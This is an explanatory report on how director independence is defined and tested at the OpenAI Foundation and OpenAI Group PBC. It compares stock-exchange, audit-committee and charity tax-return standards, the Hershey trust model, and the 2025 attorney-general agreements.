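# What director independence means in a charity-controlled AI company

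## The charity, the company and their directors

OpenAI develops artificial intelligence models and sells access to them, most famously through ChatGPT. It consists of two linked organisations. The OpenAI Foundation ("the Foundation"), formerly OpenAI, Inc., is a Delaware charity. OpenAI Group PBC ("the Group") is the for-profit company that builds and sells the models, and the Foundation appoints its board of directors. Both have the same stated purpose ("the mission"), which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most work at least as well as people, benefits all of humanity. OpenAI describes nearly all its directors as independent, which means that somebody has found them free of ties that could sway their judgment. That finding matters a great deal here because the directors supervise a very valuable business on behalf of a charity.

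According to its governance page, *Our structure*, OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015, added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to help scale its research, and took its present form on 28 October 2025. An earlier plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. OpenAI dropped that plan after the attorneys general of California and Delaware pressed it to, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The two offices then let a revised plan go ahead on conditions set out in a California memorandum of understanding and a Delaware statement of no objection ("the 2025 agreements").

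### What a board does, and what a charity is

A board of directors is the small group of people with final authority over an organisation. They choose the chief executive, set his or her pay and can dismiss him or her. They also approve the largest deals, but they rarely manage daily operations. Delaware law gives directors two main duties. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves before they decide, and the duty of loyalty requires them to put the organisation's interests ahead of their own. In an ordinary company, the shareholders elect the directors and can vote them out.

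A charity has no shareholders, so nobody owns the Foundation. Its money must serve its stated purpose, and insiders may not take any surplus for themselves. In many charities the sitting directors also choose their own successors, so no outsiders can vote out a bad board. State attorneys general provide some of the missing oversight. Under Delaware law the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, and in OpenAI's case the Delaware Department of Justice takes those to be "all of humanity". California's attorney general also has a supervisory role, because the Foundation operates and holds charitable assets there.

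The Group is a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose charter names a public purpose that its directors must weigh alongside profit. Its investors expect a return. But on safety and security issues, the directors must consider only the mission, not the stockholders' financial interests. This rule came out of the 2025 agreements, and it makes ordinary standards an odd way to judge OpenAI's board.

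### How the Foundation controls the Group

The Foundation has two different holdings in the Group, and it is easy to run them together.

The Foundation controls the Group through a special class of shares, Class N common stock. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the Foundation's board has the sole power to appoint the Group's directors, and can also remove them, for as long as the Foundation holds this stock. Only the Foundation's board can decide to give up the stock. Both the memorandum and the Delaware announcement describe the power to appoint as "sole" but not the power to remove, so neither text rules out someone else also being able to remove a director.

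Class N stock also gives the Foundation vetoes. The Group needs the Foundation's written approval to change the part of its charter that states the mission, to sell itself or its material assets, to issue more Class N stock or, with some exceptions for Class B shares, to create other shares that vote on directors. It also needs that approval to amend its corporate governance guidelines, where companies usually explain how they decide whether a director is independent, so the Foundation could block a loosening of that standard. The Foundation must give the California Attorney General at least 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change in who controls the Group, a change in the Group's mission, or the loss of its own sole right to appoint directors.

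The other holding is an investment in ordinary shares. According to OpenAI, the Foundation held 26% of the Group when the restructuring closed, a stake worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and other investors and current and former employees held the remaining 47%. The Foundation also has a warrant, a contractual right to receive more shares in the future. It will receive them only if the Group's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, and the number of shares increases the further the price is above that mark. A 26% stake worth $130 billion implies a value of about $500 billion for the whole company, so a tenfold rise in the share price would mean a value of roughly $5 trillion if the number of shares stayed the same.

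These figures go out of date quickly. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced $110 billion of new investment at a valuation of $730 billion before the new money. A shareholder with 26% who bought nothing in that round and had no protection against dilution would have ended up with about 22.6%. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the restructuring, put the Foundation's stake at close to $200 billion in September. A *New York Times* report of 1 December, which appeared on the technology site Slashdot as *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), gave a lower figure. Anyone who needs the size of the stake for a ruling should ask for the current share count rather than rely on the 26%.

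The Foundation's control does not depend on its equity stake. Aguilar and Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI’s corporate switch from nonprofit status*, point out that the Foundation could sell its entire investment and still choose the Group's board. They are campaigners with a case to make, but the California memorandum supports them on this point because it ties control to the Class N stock alone. Microsoft held slightly more of the ordinary equity than the Foundation did at closing but appoints no directors.

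### Who sits on which board

In June 2026, OpenAI's structure page listed eight Foundation directors: Sam Altman, the chief executive, and seven described as "independent directors". In July the OpenAI Foundation announced that David Vélez, the founder and chief executive of the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, the chief executive of the financial services company BNY, would join both boards. On 9 September it added Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, bringing the total to eleven. The *OpenAI Report Card*, a critics' page that grades OpenAI's first year under the 2025 agreements, also counted eleven in late October 2026. The table is current as of that count.

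| Foundation director | Place on the Group's board | OpenAI's description in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Bret Taylor (chair of both boards) | Director | Independent |
| Sam Altman (chief executive) | Director | Chief executive, not independent |
| Adam D'Angelo | Director | Independent |
| Sue Desmond-Hellmann | Director | Independent |
| Paul Nakasone | Director | Independent |
| Adebayo Ogunlesi | Director | Independent |
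| Nicole Seligman | Director | Independent |
| David Vélez | Director | Not yet appointed |
| Robin Vince | Director | Not yet appointed |
| Zico Kolter | Non-voting observer | Independent |
| Paul Christiano | Non-voting observer | Not yet appointed |

Some press reports misstate Christiano's role. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026), for instance, put him on the boards of both organisations. The OpenAI Foundation, which is the better authority on its own appointment, says he is a director of the Foundation and only an observer at the Group, where he attends board meetings and receives the papers but has no vote. The difference matters because the 2025 agreements gave OpenAI one year to have a second director who, like Kolter, serves only on the Foundation's board. Christiano would not have counted if he had voted on both boards.

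The announcements of the three newer directors do not describe any of them as an "independent director". The Foundation's announcement includes praise for Christiano as "an independent voice" on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate, but this praise concerns his opinions, so it is not evidence about his ties.

Kolter chairs the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), a committee of the Foundation's board that oversees safety and security practices across all of OpenAI. Christiano also sits on the committee. The SSC can require safety measures, up to and including halting a model's release, and its chair may not be a director of the Group.

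Nine of the eleven Foundation directors are also directors of the Group. OpenAI says the overlap is meant to make the mission, long-term incentives and commercial success advance together, and to avoid "fragmented governance". This argument has some merit, because a parent whose directors had no inside knowledge of the subsidiary would have trouble supervising it. The *OpenAI Report Card* criticizes the overlap as a structural conflict of interest, since the same people owe duties to a charitable mission and to a company under pressure to reward its investors.

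The Foundation's strongest power over the Group is to replace its directors, but nine of the eleven Foundation directors who would vote on that also sit on the Group's board. If the Foundation's board decides by simple majority, removing anyone takes six votes. Kolter and Christiano, the two who aren't on the Group's board, would need four of the other nine to join them, and each of those four would be voting on a colleague. The charity does have legal control, but whether anybody would use it against the Group depends mostly on the character and ties of those nine people.

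### Independent of whom, and for which decision

A director is independent of somebody in particular, so the label "independent" means little until one knows of whom. Suppose a director is a partner in an investment fund that owns a large block of Group shares. She has never worked for OpenAI, had not met its chief executive before joining the board, and would dismiss him if he did badly. She is independent of management but plainly not of the investors.

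A director's independence depends on the decision being made as much as on the person. A fund partner on the board might be an excellent judge of the chief executive's pay but a poor judge of whether to delay a profitable model on safety grounds, if the delay would cost her fund money. If the board certifies her as independent once, for all purposes, it has established that she can judge pay but not that she can judge the delay.

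At OpenAI the label covers three questions, and a director can pass on one of them and fail on another.

Director independence usually means independence from management, which at OpenAI is Altman and the executives who work under him. A director who draws a salary from the Group, or shares a private business with its chief executive, will find it hard to question him seriously. The concern extends to the charity because Altman also sits on the Foundation's board, which appoints the directors who supervise him.

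Director independence includes independence from the Group's investors and commercial partners, which are often the same firms. The investment round of February 2026 included $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from Nvidia and SoftBank, and OpenAI announced alongside it a strategic partnership with Amazon and a supply of computing capacity from Nvidia. A director with ties to such a firm might favour it as an investor, a supplier, or both, and a check of the shareholder list alone would miss the commercial relationship.

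Directors are not usually expected to be independent of their company's financial success. Shareholders generally like them to own stock, on the theory that people look after what they own. Under the Group's mission-only rule, such ownership can create a conflict. The charter forbids directors to take stockholders' returns into account when they consider whether a model is safe to release, but a large personal holding gives a director a reason to do so. Even a director who owns no stock and cares only about the charity can want the share price to rise, because the Foundation's wealth consists largely of Group shares and a higher price would pay for more grants.

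These questions do not cover independence from the Foundation itself. Outside investors in a company with a controlling shareholder usually worry that the directors will favour that shareholder over everyone else, and those in the Group may well share that worry. From the public's side, though, the whole design exists to secure loyalty to the Foundation's mission, and the danger is that the Foundation's directors will come to think like the Group's.

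Independence is different from being disinterested, which means having no personal stake in a particular decision, whatever other ties a director has. If the Group wants to lease an office building, a director who owns the building and has no other connection with the company may be independent of management but is not disinterested in the lease. A director who is the chief executive's brother and has no stake in the building is disinterested in the lease but not independent of management. The building's owner can leave the room for the discussion and vote on the lease, which is called recusal, and return for the next item. The brother has a conflict on every item that involves the chief executive, so recusal from one vote would not resolve it.

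The 2025 agreements require a majority of independent directors on the Group's board and let that board decide who qualifies. In September 2026 Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to disclose which directors it considers independent and what standard it applies. A stock exchange would impose its own standard, but only on a listed company. By 8 June 2026 OpenAI had filed confidential paperwork for a possible listing (ABC News, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*, 2026). It was still private when *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) described a listing as possible in 2027.

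## Applying the stock-exchange tests and the charity tax return's test

A board that has to decide for itself who is independent can borrow a definition from the listing rules of the two big American stock exchanges, a federal rule on audit committees, or the tax return that charities file each year. Only the tax return's definition applies to OpenAI today, and it covers the Foundation's board, not the Group's. The others would apply to the Group if it listed its shares. The Group's board could adopt one of them now, and anyone checking its decisions can test the directors against all of these definitions.

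### The two exchanges' tests

Under Section 303A.02 of the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) Listed Company Manual, a director counts as independent only if the board positively finds that he or she has no material relationship with the company. The finding must also cover indirect relationships, such as those a director has as a partner, shareholder or officer of an organisation that deals with the company. The NYSE does not define "material" because it reasons that no list could anticipate every conflict. Boards must instead consider all the relevant facts and look at each relationship from the other organisation's standpoint as well as the director's, since a contract that matters little to a director personally may be keeping her employer in business.

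The board has no discretion under the bright-line tests, which are fixed thresholds that disqualify a director automatically. Nasdaq's Rule 5605(a)(2) also combines a general finding with fixed thresholds, but the details differ.

| | NYSE 303A.02 | Nasdaq 5605(a)(2) |
|---|---|---|
| General finding by the board | No material relationship with the company | No relationship that, in the board's opinion, would interfere with independent judgment |
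| Employment | Director was an employee, or a close relative an executive officer, within the last three years | Same |
| Pay | Director or close relative received more than $120,000 in any 12 months of the last three years, not counting directors' fees | Same |
| Whose business dealings count | A firm where the director is a current employee or a close relative is a current executive officer | An organisation where the director or a close relative is a partner, controlling shareholder or executive officer |
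| Limit on payments in either direction | The greater of $1 million or 2% of the other firm's revenue, in any of the last three fiscal years | The greater of $200,000 or 5% of the recipient's revenue, in the current or any of the last three fiscal years |

Both exchanges also disqualify people with certain recent ties to the listed company's auditor, and executives of another company where one of the listed company's executives helps set pay.

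Nasdaq's general finding is worded more broadly than the NYSE's, which concerns relationships with the company. If a director and the chief executive own a ranch together, their relationship is not clearly one with the company, so a board that wanted to ignore it could probably read the NYSE rule in a way that allowed it to. Nasdaq's wording covers a relationship with anyone that would interfere with the director's judgment. Under both rules, though, the board decides whether its own members are independent.

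The fixed thresholds have gaps. Directors' fees do not count towards the $120,000 threshold, however large they are. The payment tests depend on the director's current position, so someone who ran a major supplier until last month passes them, even though the payments count for three years.

Under the NYSE rule, donations to charities do not count as payments. If a listed company gives a charity more than the greater of $1 million or 2% of the charity's revenue in a year, and one of the company's independent directors is an executive officer there, the company must disclose the gift and its board must consider whether the tie is material. But no amount automatically disqualifies the director. Nasdaq exempts only donations under automatic matching programmes, which implies that other donations count as payments. The difference could matter for an AI developer, because the universities and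 research institutes it might fund also employ many of the experts it might want as directors.

When the NYSE applies its fixed thresholds, it treats any parent or subsidiary in the same consolidated group as part of the company. If the Group were listed, a payment from the Foundation to a director might therefore count against that director's independence, depending partly on whether the two organisations consolidate their accounts.

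### A worked example

Suppose a director of the Group is also the chief executive of a firm that has annual revenue of $500 million and sells the Group $12 million of services. Under the NYSE test, the limit is the greater of $1 million or 2% of the firm's revenue. Here that is $10 million, so she is not independent. Under the Nasdaq test, the limit is the greater of $200,000 or 5% of the recipient's revenue. Her firm is the recipient, so the limit is $25 million and she passes.

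Now suppose the firm sells the Group nothing and instead buys $8 million of AI services from it. The NYSE limit is still $10 million, so she passes, because that limit depends on the firm's revenue whichever way the money flows. The Nasdaq limit now depends on the Group's revenue, because the Group receives the payments. If the Group's revenue were $10 billion, the limit would be $500 million, and the firm could spend its entire revenue on the Group's models without disqualifying its chief executive under that test.

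The table adds two more firms, one very small and one very large, and keeps the assumption that the Group's revenue is $10 billion.

| Revenue of the director's firm | Deal with the Group | NYSE limit and result | Nasdaq limit and result |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million | Sells $12 million | $10 million, fails | $25 million, passes |
| $500 million | Buys $8 million | $10 million, passes | $500 million, passes |
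| $3 million | Sells $500,000 | $1 million, passes | $200,000, fails |
| $100 billion | Sells $1.5 billion | $2 billion, passes | $5 billion, passes |

The $3 million firm gets a sixth of its revenue from the Group, yet its owner passes the NYSE test because the test's limit never falls below $1 million. For firms that sell to the Group, the NYSE and Nasdaq limits are both $1 million when the firm's revenue is $20 million. Nasdaq is stricter below that revenue, and the NYSE is stricter above it.

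The chief executive of the $100 billion firm will pass both tests even if the firm sells the Group $1.5 billion of computing capacity. When a firm sells to the Group, the limits measure only how much the firm depends on the Group. If a developer can get the capacity it needs from only a few suppliers, the more natural worry is how much the Group depends on the firm.

Even if a director passes the thresholds, the board still has to make its general finding. It could decide that the $8 million purchase is material, for instance because the firm's main product would not work without the Group's models. Outsiders can check such a judgment only if the board publishes its reasons.

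### Why a large shareholding is no bar

None of the fixed thresholds concerns the number of shares a director owns. The NYSE says it is concerned with independence from management, so it does not regard "ownership of even a significant amount of stock, by itself" as a bar to being independent. Nasdaq takes the same view in its guidance on Rule 5605.

The reasoning is sound for an ordinary listed company. The usual danger there is that executives will run the business for their own benefit, by overpaying themselves or buying other companies just to make theirs bigger, and that directors who like them or owe them favours will let it happen. A director with $50 million in shares loses money when executives do this, so she has a good reason to stand up to them. The words "by itself" also let the board consider other facts about her shares, such as whether the chief executive lent her the money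 to buy them.

But the argument supports only the conclusion that the shareholder is independent of management. The NYSE also did not write its test for a company with a mission-only rule like the Group's.

### The stricter rule for audit committees

An audit committee is the group of directors who hire the outside auditor, supervise its work and handle complaints about the accounts. The exchanges must refuse to list a company whose audit committee does not meet the conditions in Rule 10A-3 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of securities markets. The rule's full text is in *Listing standards relating to audit committees* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations.

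Members of the committee may not accept any consulting, advisory or other compensatory fee from the company or its subsidiaries, apart from their pay as directors. There is no minimum, so a $5,000 consulting fee would keep a director off the committee even though it is far below the exchanges' $120,000 limit.

The ban also covers fees to a director's spouse, minor children and children who live at home. It covers fees to a firm in which the director is a partner or executive officer, but only if the firm provides accounting, consulting, legal, investment banking or financial advisory services. Chips, cloud capacity and training data are not on that list. So if the $12 million in the example paid for legal advice, the director could not serve on the audit committee of a company listed on either exchange. If it paid for space in a data centre, the fee ban would not apply. She would still be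 ineligible at an NYSE company, where audit committee members must also pass the exchange's own test, but she might be eligible at a Nasdaq company.

Members of the committee also may not be "affiliated persons" of the company, which means people who control it, whom it controls, or who share a controller with it. A person who owns no more than 10% of any class of voting shares and is not an executive officer is deemed not to control the company. Someone who owns more than 10% loses that protection but is not presumed to have control. In a company worth $730 billion with a single class of shares, a 10% stake would be worth $73 billion, so a director could own billions of dollars of stock and still be well below the threshold.

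The Foundation controls the Group and is therefore its affiliate. A director who is also an employee of the Foundation would count as an affiliate too, and could not serve on the Group's audit committee if the Group were listed. But the rule exempts a director who sits on both boards, if that director otherwise meets its conditions at both organisations and receives only ordinary pay for board work. The company would not have to disclose that it relies on this exemption or assess whether doing so weakens the committee, as it would for most of the rule's other exemptions.

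If the Group were listed, sitting on both of OpenAI's boards would therefore not bar any of the nine shared directors from its audit committee, although Altman could not serve because he is the chief executive. Allowing the overlap is reasonable for an audit, since a parent and its subsidiary both need accurate accounts. But this does not show that the overlap is harmless when the Foundation's board has to decide whether to overrule the Group's.

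### The controlled-company exemption

A listed company is a controlled company if one person, group or other company holds more than half of the votes for directors. The NYSE exempts such a company from having a majority of independent directors and from having nominating and pay committees made up entirely of independent directors. The company must still have an audit committee of at least three people who meet the independence tests in both Rule 10A-3 and Section 303A.02. Nasdaq has a similar exemption. The usual argument for these exemptions is that a controlling holder can protect itself by replacing directors who let management misbehave.

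The Group would probably qualify for the exemption because the Foundation alone appoints the Group's directors. The exemption depends on votes for directors, not on the size of anyone's investment. The exchange would have to accept that an appointment right attached to Class N stock counts as voting power, but it would be strange to treat complete control of the board as less than 51% of the votes.

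If the Group used the exemption, it would have to say so publicly. The exchange would then require only the members of the audit committee, perhaps three people, to meet its definition of independence. The promise of an independent majority would depend only on the 2025 agreements.

The usual argument for the exemption is also weaker at OpenAI than elsewhere. The argument requires the controlling holder to be someone other than the directors, which is mostly not the case here because the two boards overlap.

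The exemption is optional. A newly listed company that does not use it gets time to comply with the NYSE's rules. Its nominating, pay and audit committees each need at least one independent member at about the time of listing, an independent majority about 90 days later, and only independent members after about a year. The company also has a year to reach an independent majority on its board.

### How Hershey applies the rules

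The Hershey Company, the American chocolate maker, is a listed company controlled by a charitable trust. The company's founder, Milton Hershey, and his wife set up the trust in 1909 to support a school for disadvantaged children. According to Hershey's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting and Proxy Statement* (2026), the document that shareholders receive before they vote, the trustee held about 28% of all shares in March 2026. Almost all of the trustee's shares carry ten votes each, so it had 79.0% of the votes in the election of nine of the eleven directors.

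Hershey's arrangement is fairly close to OpenAI's, in which the Foundation held 26% of the equity at closing and appoints all the directors. But Hershey's ordinary shareholders elect the other two directors in a separate vote, in which the trustee has only 1.42% of the votes.

Three Hershey directors, Maria Kraus, Cordel Robbin-Coker and Harold Singleton III, also sit on the board of the trustee, Hershey Trust Company, and on the governing body of the school. Hershey buys goods and services from these organisations and from companies the trust owns, and also sells to them. Its board still found all three independent because they receive no pay from Hershey, the trustee or the school except the ordinary fees of a Hershey director, and because they do not vote on Hershey's dealings with the trustee, the school or the trust's companies. The board found ten of the eleven nominees for 2026 independent,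 all except the chief executive, Kirk Tanner.

Hershey's board went beyond the rules by applying the standard for audit-committee members to every director. Its nominating and pay committees also consist entirely of independent directors, which the NYSE does not require of a controlled company.

But a director can count as independent at Hershey without being independent of the trust. Kraus chairs the boards of both the trustee and the school. She is also Hershey's independent chair and a member of its audit committee, and since February 2026 Hershey's board has needed the trustee's agreement to its choice of chair. Hershey's executive committee reviews and approves the company's deals with the trustee and the school. In March 2026 Kraus chaired that committee, and Robbin-Coker, as chair of another committee, was one of its other four members. If both stand aside from those deals, three members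 are left to decide. This fits the exchange's aim of having directors who can stand up to Tanner, because a seat on the trustee's board gives a director no reason to go easy on him.

OpenAI could easily be as open as Hershey, which names the directors who have ties to its parent, describes the ties and explains why the board did not think they mattered. Shareholders who disagree can see the specific facts and reasoning behind the board's decision.

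Hershey's recusals would be much harder for OpenAI to copy. Eight of Hershey's eleven directors have no seat at the trust, so they can still vote when the other three stand aside. If all nine of OpenAI's shared directors stood aside, only Kolter and Christiano would remain on the Foundation's board. Hershey's conflicts also tend to arise in separate transactions, such as a purchase from a company that the trust owns. Outside those transactions, the trust and the other shareholders mostly want the same thing, since the school benefits when Hershey makes money. The Foundation's mission may sometimes require the Group to make less money, and that conflict could arise in almost any decision about what to build or release.

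### The status of OpenAI's listing

Three months after OpenAI sent its draft paperwork to the SEC, *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount* (Estrada, 2026) reported that Altman had ruled out a listing that year. Altman told *Fortune* that "everything happening with safety" made it a bad time to go public. OpenAI had not announced a target date.

The draft is confidential, so outsiders cannot see which directors it treats as independent, which exchange's definition it uses, or whether the Group plans to use the controlled-company exemption. They will be able to if OpenAI goes ahead with the offering. Item 407(a) of the SEC's Regulation S-K requires a company to identify its independent directors and the definition it applied. The company must also describe the types of relationship its board considered for each of them, even those it decided were unimportant. This is most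 of what Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI in September to disclose. The public version of the filing, a Form S-1, would probably be the most useful document yet for checking the "independent" label.

### The charity tax return's test

Most large American charities file Form 990, an annual return that is open to the public. On it they state how many voting members their board had at the end of the year and how many of those were independent. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, defines the term in its instructions. A board member is independent only if all of these conditions held throughout the year:

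- The member received no pay as an officer or employee of the charity or a related organisation, and no reportable pay from anyone else for services to them.
- The member received no more than $10,000 from them as an independent contractor, leaving aside reasonable pay for serving on the board.
- Neither the member nor a family member took part, directly or through another organisation, in a transaction with the charity that it must report on Schedule L, the part of the return for dealings with insiders.
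- Neither took part in a transaction with a related organisation that would belong on Schedule L if that organisation had to file one.

The Group is a related organisation because the Foundation controls it. A Foundation director who took a salary from the Group would therefore fail the charity tax return's test, and so would one who earned $15,000 from it as a consultant. That consulting fee would be below the exchanges' $120,000 limit.

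Form 990 is stricter than the exchanges about the size of a business deal but looser about which firms count. A deal generally belongs on Schedule L once payments for the year exceed $100,000, and a smaller single transaction can be enough. But the schedule covers a deal with a director's firm only if insiders hold more than 35% of the firm. Suppose the chief executive whose $500 million firm sells the Group $12 million of services is also a director of the Foundation. If she owns 40% of the firm, she is not independent under Form 990. If she is a hired manager with no significant stake, the sale generally does not count against her, although it would disqualify her under the NYSE test.

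OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024 lists nine voting members, eight of them independent. Altman, who signed it in November 2025 as director, president and chief executive, is presumably the one not counted as independent. The return for 2020 listed eight voting members, four of them independent, and the return for 2023 listed three, all independent.

The Foundation has since filed a return for 2025, which is the source of the $167 billion figure in the press. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) dates that valuation to 31 December 2025, before the February 2026 investment round. The most recent official count of independent directors is on line 4 of the return's first page, but it predates the arrival of Vélez, Vince and Christiano.

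The number of independent directors on the charity's tax return is weak evidence. The charity does the counting itself, and the IRS expects only a reasonable effort to find out the facts, such as sending each director a questionnaire once a year. The return gives the total without identifying the directors counted, so a reader cannot tell which directors passed the test or how narrowly.

The Foundation also answered "no" on its 2024 return to all three questions about whether it had reportable business dealings with its directors, their relatives or firms they controlled. This is not very reassuring, because the Foundation itself had one employee and revenue of $691,271 that year. Its subsidiaries ran the commercial business, and the three answers do not cover deals that a subsidiary made.

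### What a director can have and still pass

A hypothetical director retired last year as chief executive of a chip maker that sells the Group billions of dollars of hardware. She still owns a stake in the chip maker, far too small to give her control. She also owns $200 million of Group stock, and she and the Group's chief executive are partners in a private investment business that has no dealings with OpenAI.

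She would pass every fixed threshold in all four tests. She no longer works for the chip maker, so the exchanges' payment limits do not apply to her. Chips are not advisory services, and her stake in the Group is far below 10%. Her partnership is with the chief executive personally, not with the company. Form 990 has a separate question about business relationships between a charity's directors and officers, but the answer does not affect the number of independent members.

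A careful board could still decide she isn't independent. Under the NYSE's general finding it could cite her shares in a major supplier, and under Nasdaq's it could also cite the partnership. But a friendly board could call her independent without breaking any rules.

The board also would not have to ask how she might vote on a particular question. Apart from the extra conditions for certain committees, the tests give one answer per director, whatever the board is deciding. They don't cover the mission, or whether she knows enough about AI to challenge the people who build it. A board could apply all four tests correctly without ever discussing that she would lose $50 million if a delay on safety grounds cut the Group's share price by a quarter.

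## Reading the promise to the attorneys general, and how a court would test it

The 2025 agreements contain the only public standard of independence written specifically for OpenAI. California's version is two sentences in paragraph 15 of the memorandum that the California Attorney General and OpenAI signed in October 2025. It requires a majority of the Group's directors to be independent, which means they may not be employees or managers and must have "no relationship or interest that could compromise their judgment". The Group's board decides whether directors meet that last condition.

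### What the wording covers

On its face, paragraph 15 is broader than either exchange's definition of independence. Nasdaq's general finding concerns relationships that would interfere with a director's judgment, while paragraph 15 covers any that could. It also covers interests, and makes no exception for company stock. A director with $200 million of Group shares has an interest that could plainly affect her view of whether to delay a product. The memorandum does not include the NYSE's position that a large shareholding alone does not prevent a director from being independent.

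Paragraph 15 also gives a purpose for the requirement, which is oversight that "reinforces accountability and mission alignment". That supports reading "judgment" to include judgment about the mission as well as management's performance. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) supports the same reading. In it, Attorney General Rob Bonta said the concessions would ensure that charitable assets serve their intended purpose and that safety has priority.

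The directors apply this wording to themselves, and paragraph 15 has no financial threshold, look-back period or rule about relatives. An executive could count as independent the day after resigning if the rest of the board were satisfied. The board does not have to publish its finding, give reasons or reconsider when a director's circumstances change. A director does not have to leave the room while her colleagues discuss her independence.

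The promise also requires fewer independent directors than OpenAI publicly describes. The Group has nine directors, and only a majority, five, must be independent. It could have four who are not, Altman and three others, and still comply. A nominating committee could therefore say openly that it doubted the independence of three colleagues without putting OpenAI in breach.

Paragraph 16 requires the Group to have three committees made up only of independent directors, for audit and risk, for pay, and for nominations and governance. This would matter most after a listing, because if the Group used the controlled-company exemption, the exchange would require only the audit committee to be independent, while the memorandum would still require it of all three. The memorandum doesn't define independence separately for committees, so the board's finding under paragraph 15 presumably determines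 who may serve. The nominating committee can only recommend new directors, because the Foundation's board appoints them.

### The charity's own board

The memorandum does not require any director of the Foundation to be independent. Its promise of an independent majority covers only the subsidiary's board. Paragraph 5 requires the Foundation's directors to further the mission and to act with loyalty and care, but these duties are the same whether or not a director has a serious conflict.

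This gap is easy to miss because the Group's independent directors also sit on the Foundation's board. But if the Group had only the required five independent directors, they would be five of the Foundation's eleven, which is not a majority unless Kolter or Christiano also qualified. The Foundation could also end this overlap, fill its own board with OpenAI's investors and suppliers, and still comply with paragraph 15. This is odd because the SSC, which can halt a model's release, is a committee of the Foundation.

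For the charity, the memorandum instead requires some separation from the Group. Paragraph 10 keeps the SSC's chair off the Group's board, and paragraph 14 required the same of at least one other Foundation director within a year. This keeps two people from owing duties to both organisations, but it does not make them independent, because either could still be a partner in a fund with a large block of Group shares.

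Christiano's appointment appears to have satisfied paragraph 14, and the *OpenAI Report Card*, which is otherwise very critical, accepts that it did. The wording leaves one small doubt because it refers to "at least one current NFP director", NFP being the memorandum's name for the Foundation. If "current" means someone who was already a director in October 2025, one of the existing directors should have left the Group's board, and adding a newcomer was not enough. The Delaware Department of Justice described the same commitment as having at least two Foundation directors who are not on the Group's board, and his appointment clearly satisfies that. The Delaware reading is probably the sensible one. Under the stricter reading, eight people would have remained on both boards instead of nine.

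Paragraph 21 requires directors who sit on both boards to take annual training about the duties they owe to each. The Group's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers provide it. Training helps a director who is confused about which organisation she is acting for, and with nine people on both boards that confusion is a real risk. It does much less for a director who understands her duties but has a financial reason to neglect them. An officer of the subsidiary is also training the people who are supposed to supervise it on the charity's behalf, which is a little awkward.

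### The mission-only rule

The mission-only rule comes from paragraph 8, which bars the Group's board from considering stockholders' financial interests or "any other interest" on safety and security issues. The rule relies on Section 141(a) of Delaware's corporation statute, which lets a charter depart from the default that the board runs the company.

This affects what an independence finding ought to establish. A director is doing her job when she considers how the Group's prices affect investors, but the charter forbids her to consider that effect at all when the Group decides whether a model is safe to release. Paragraphs 8 and 15, read together, suggest asking whether any relationship or interest could compromise each director's judgment on a matter where investors' money may not count. The Group's board does not have to frame the question that way, but an attorney general could reasonably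 ask it to.

One weakness of the rule is its scope. OpenAI has not said publicly what it counts as a safety or security issue, as Not For Private Gain pointed out in September 2026. It is therefore unclear whether the rule covers the budget for safety research or the company's position on a proposed safety law. The coalition had already expressed regret, in its *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), that the rule does not expressly cover lobbying. Whoever classifies a decision also determines whether the directors may consider stockholders' financial interests when they make it.

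The other is that the mission is broad enough for directors to bring financial considerations back in. A director could argue that an early release serves humanity because the revenue pays for research, or because a less careful competitor would otherwise take the lead. She might be right. But a large shareholding gives her a reason to find the argument convincing, and nobody outside the boardroom could tell whether she would have believed it without the shares, so the rule cannot replace a check on the directors' interests.

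The scholar Alnoor Ebrahim told Fortune (2026) that it will be hard to hold the boards accountable for safety because neither organisation's stated mission explicitly mentions it. This seems a little too pessimistic. The Delaware Department of Justice described the mission as including the "safe development and distribution" of the technology, and paragraph 4 of the memorandum requires the Group to publish the OpenAI Charter, an earlier statement of principles that covers long-term safety, as its guide to carrying out the mission. But the OpenAI Charter is separate from the Group's corporate charter. The OpenAI Charter's best-known commitment is to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. Not For Private Gain noted in 2025 that this commitment would need to be in the corporate charter to bind the Group legally, and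 it is not.

A director who follows the mission-only rule at investors' expense also has some reason to fear removal. According to the coalition's 2025 statement, either the Foundation or a two-thirds vote of shareholders can remove a Group director. Shareholders other than the Foundation can remove at most a third of the board in any twelve months, or three of the present nine directors. Such a vote would be hard to win. If every ordinary share had one vote and the Foundation voted its original 26% against removal, about 90% of the remaining shares would have to support it. Microsoft, which held 27% at closing, could then block removal by joining the Foundation. The threat is modest, but it would become more serious if the Foundation sold its shares.

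### The coalition's findings

The full Delaware statement includes the independent majority, the three committees and the training, according to the paragraph-by-paragraph citations in Not For Private Gain. Delaware's announcement mentions none of them, so someone who read only that might think that only California had required them. Delaware's text, like California's, leaves the Group's board to decide whether an outside tie compromises a director.

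Not For Private Gain is an advocate, and its findings should be read with that in mind. The people who signed them work for two campaigning organisations, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and Encode AI, and call the restructuring a major loss for the public. But their compliance table is fairly restrained. Of the twenty commitments it covers, they rated five "compliant", eight "presumed compliant" and three "potentially noncompliant". They described the other four as partly met, uncertain or still to be determined, and declared none broken. These are the ratings that bear on independence.

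| Commitment | California paragraph | Delaware paragraph | Coalition's rating, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission-only rule | 8 | 6 | Potentially noncompliant |
| SSC chair not on the Group's board | 10 | 8 | Presumed compliant |
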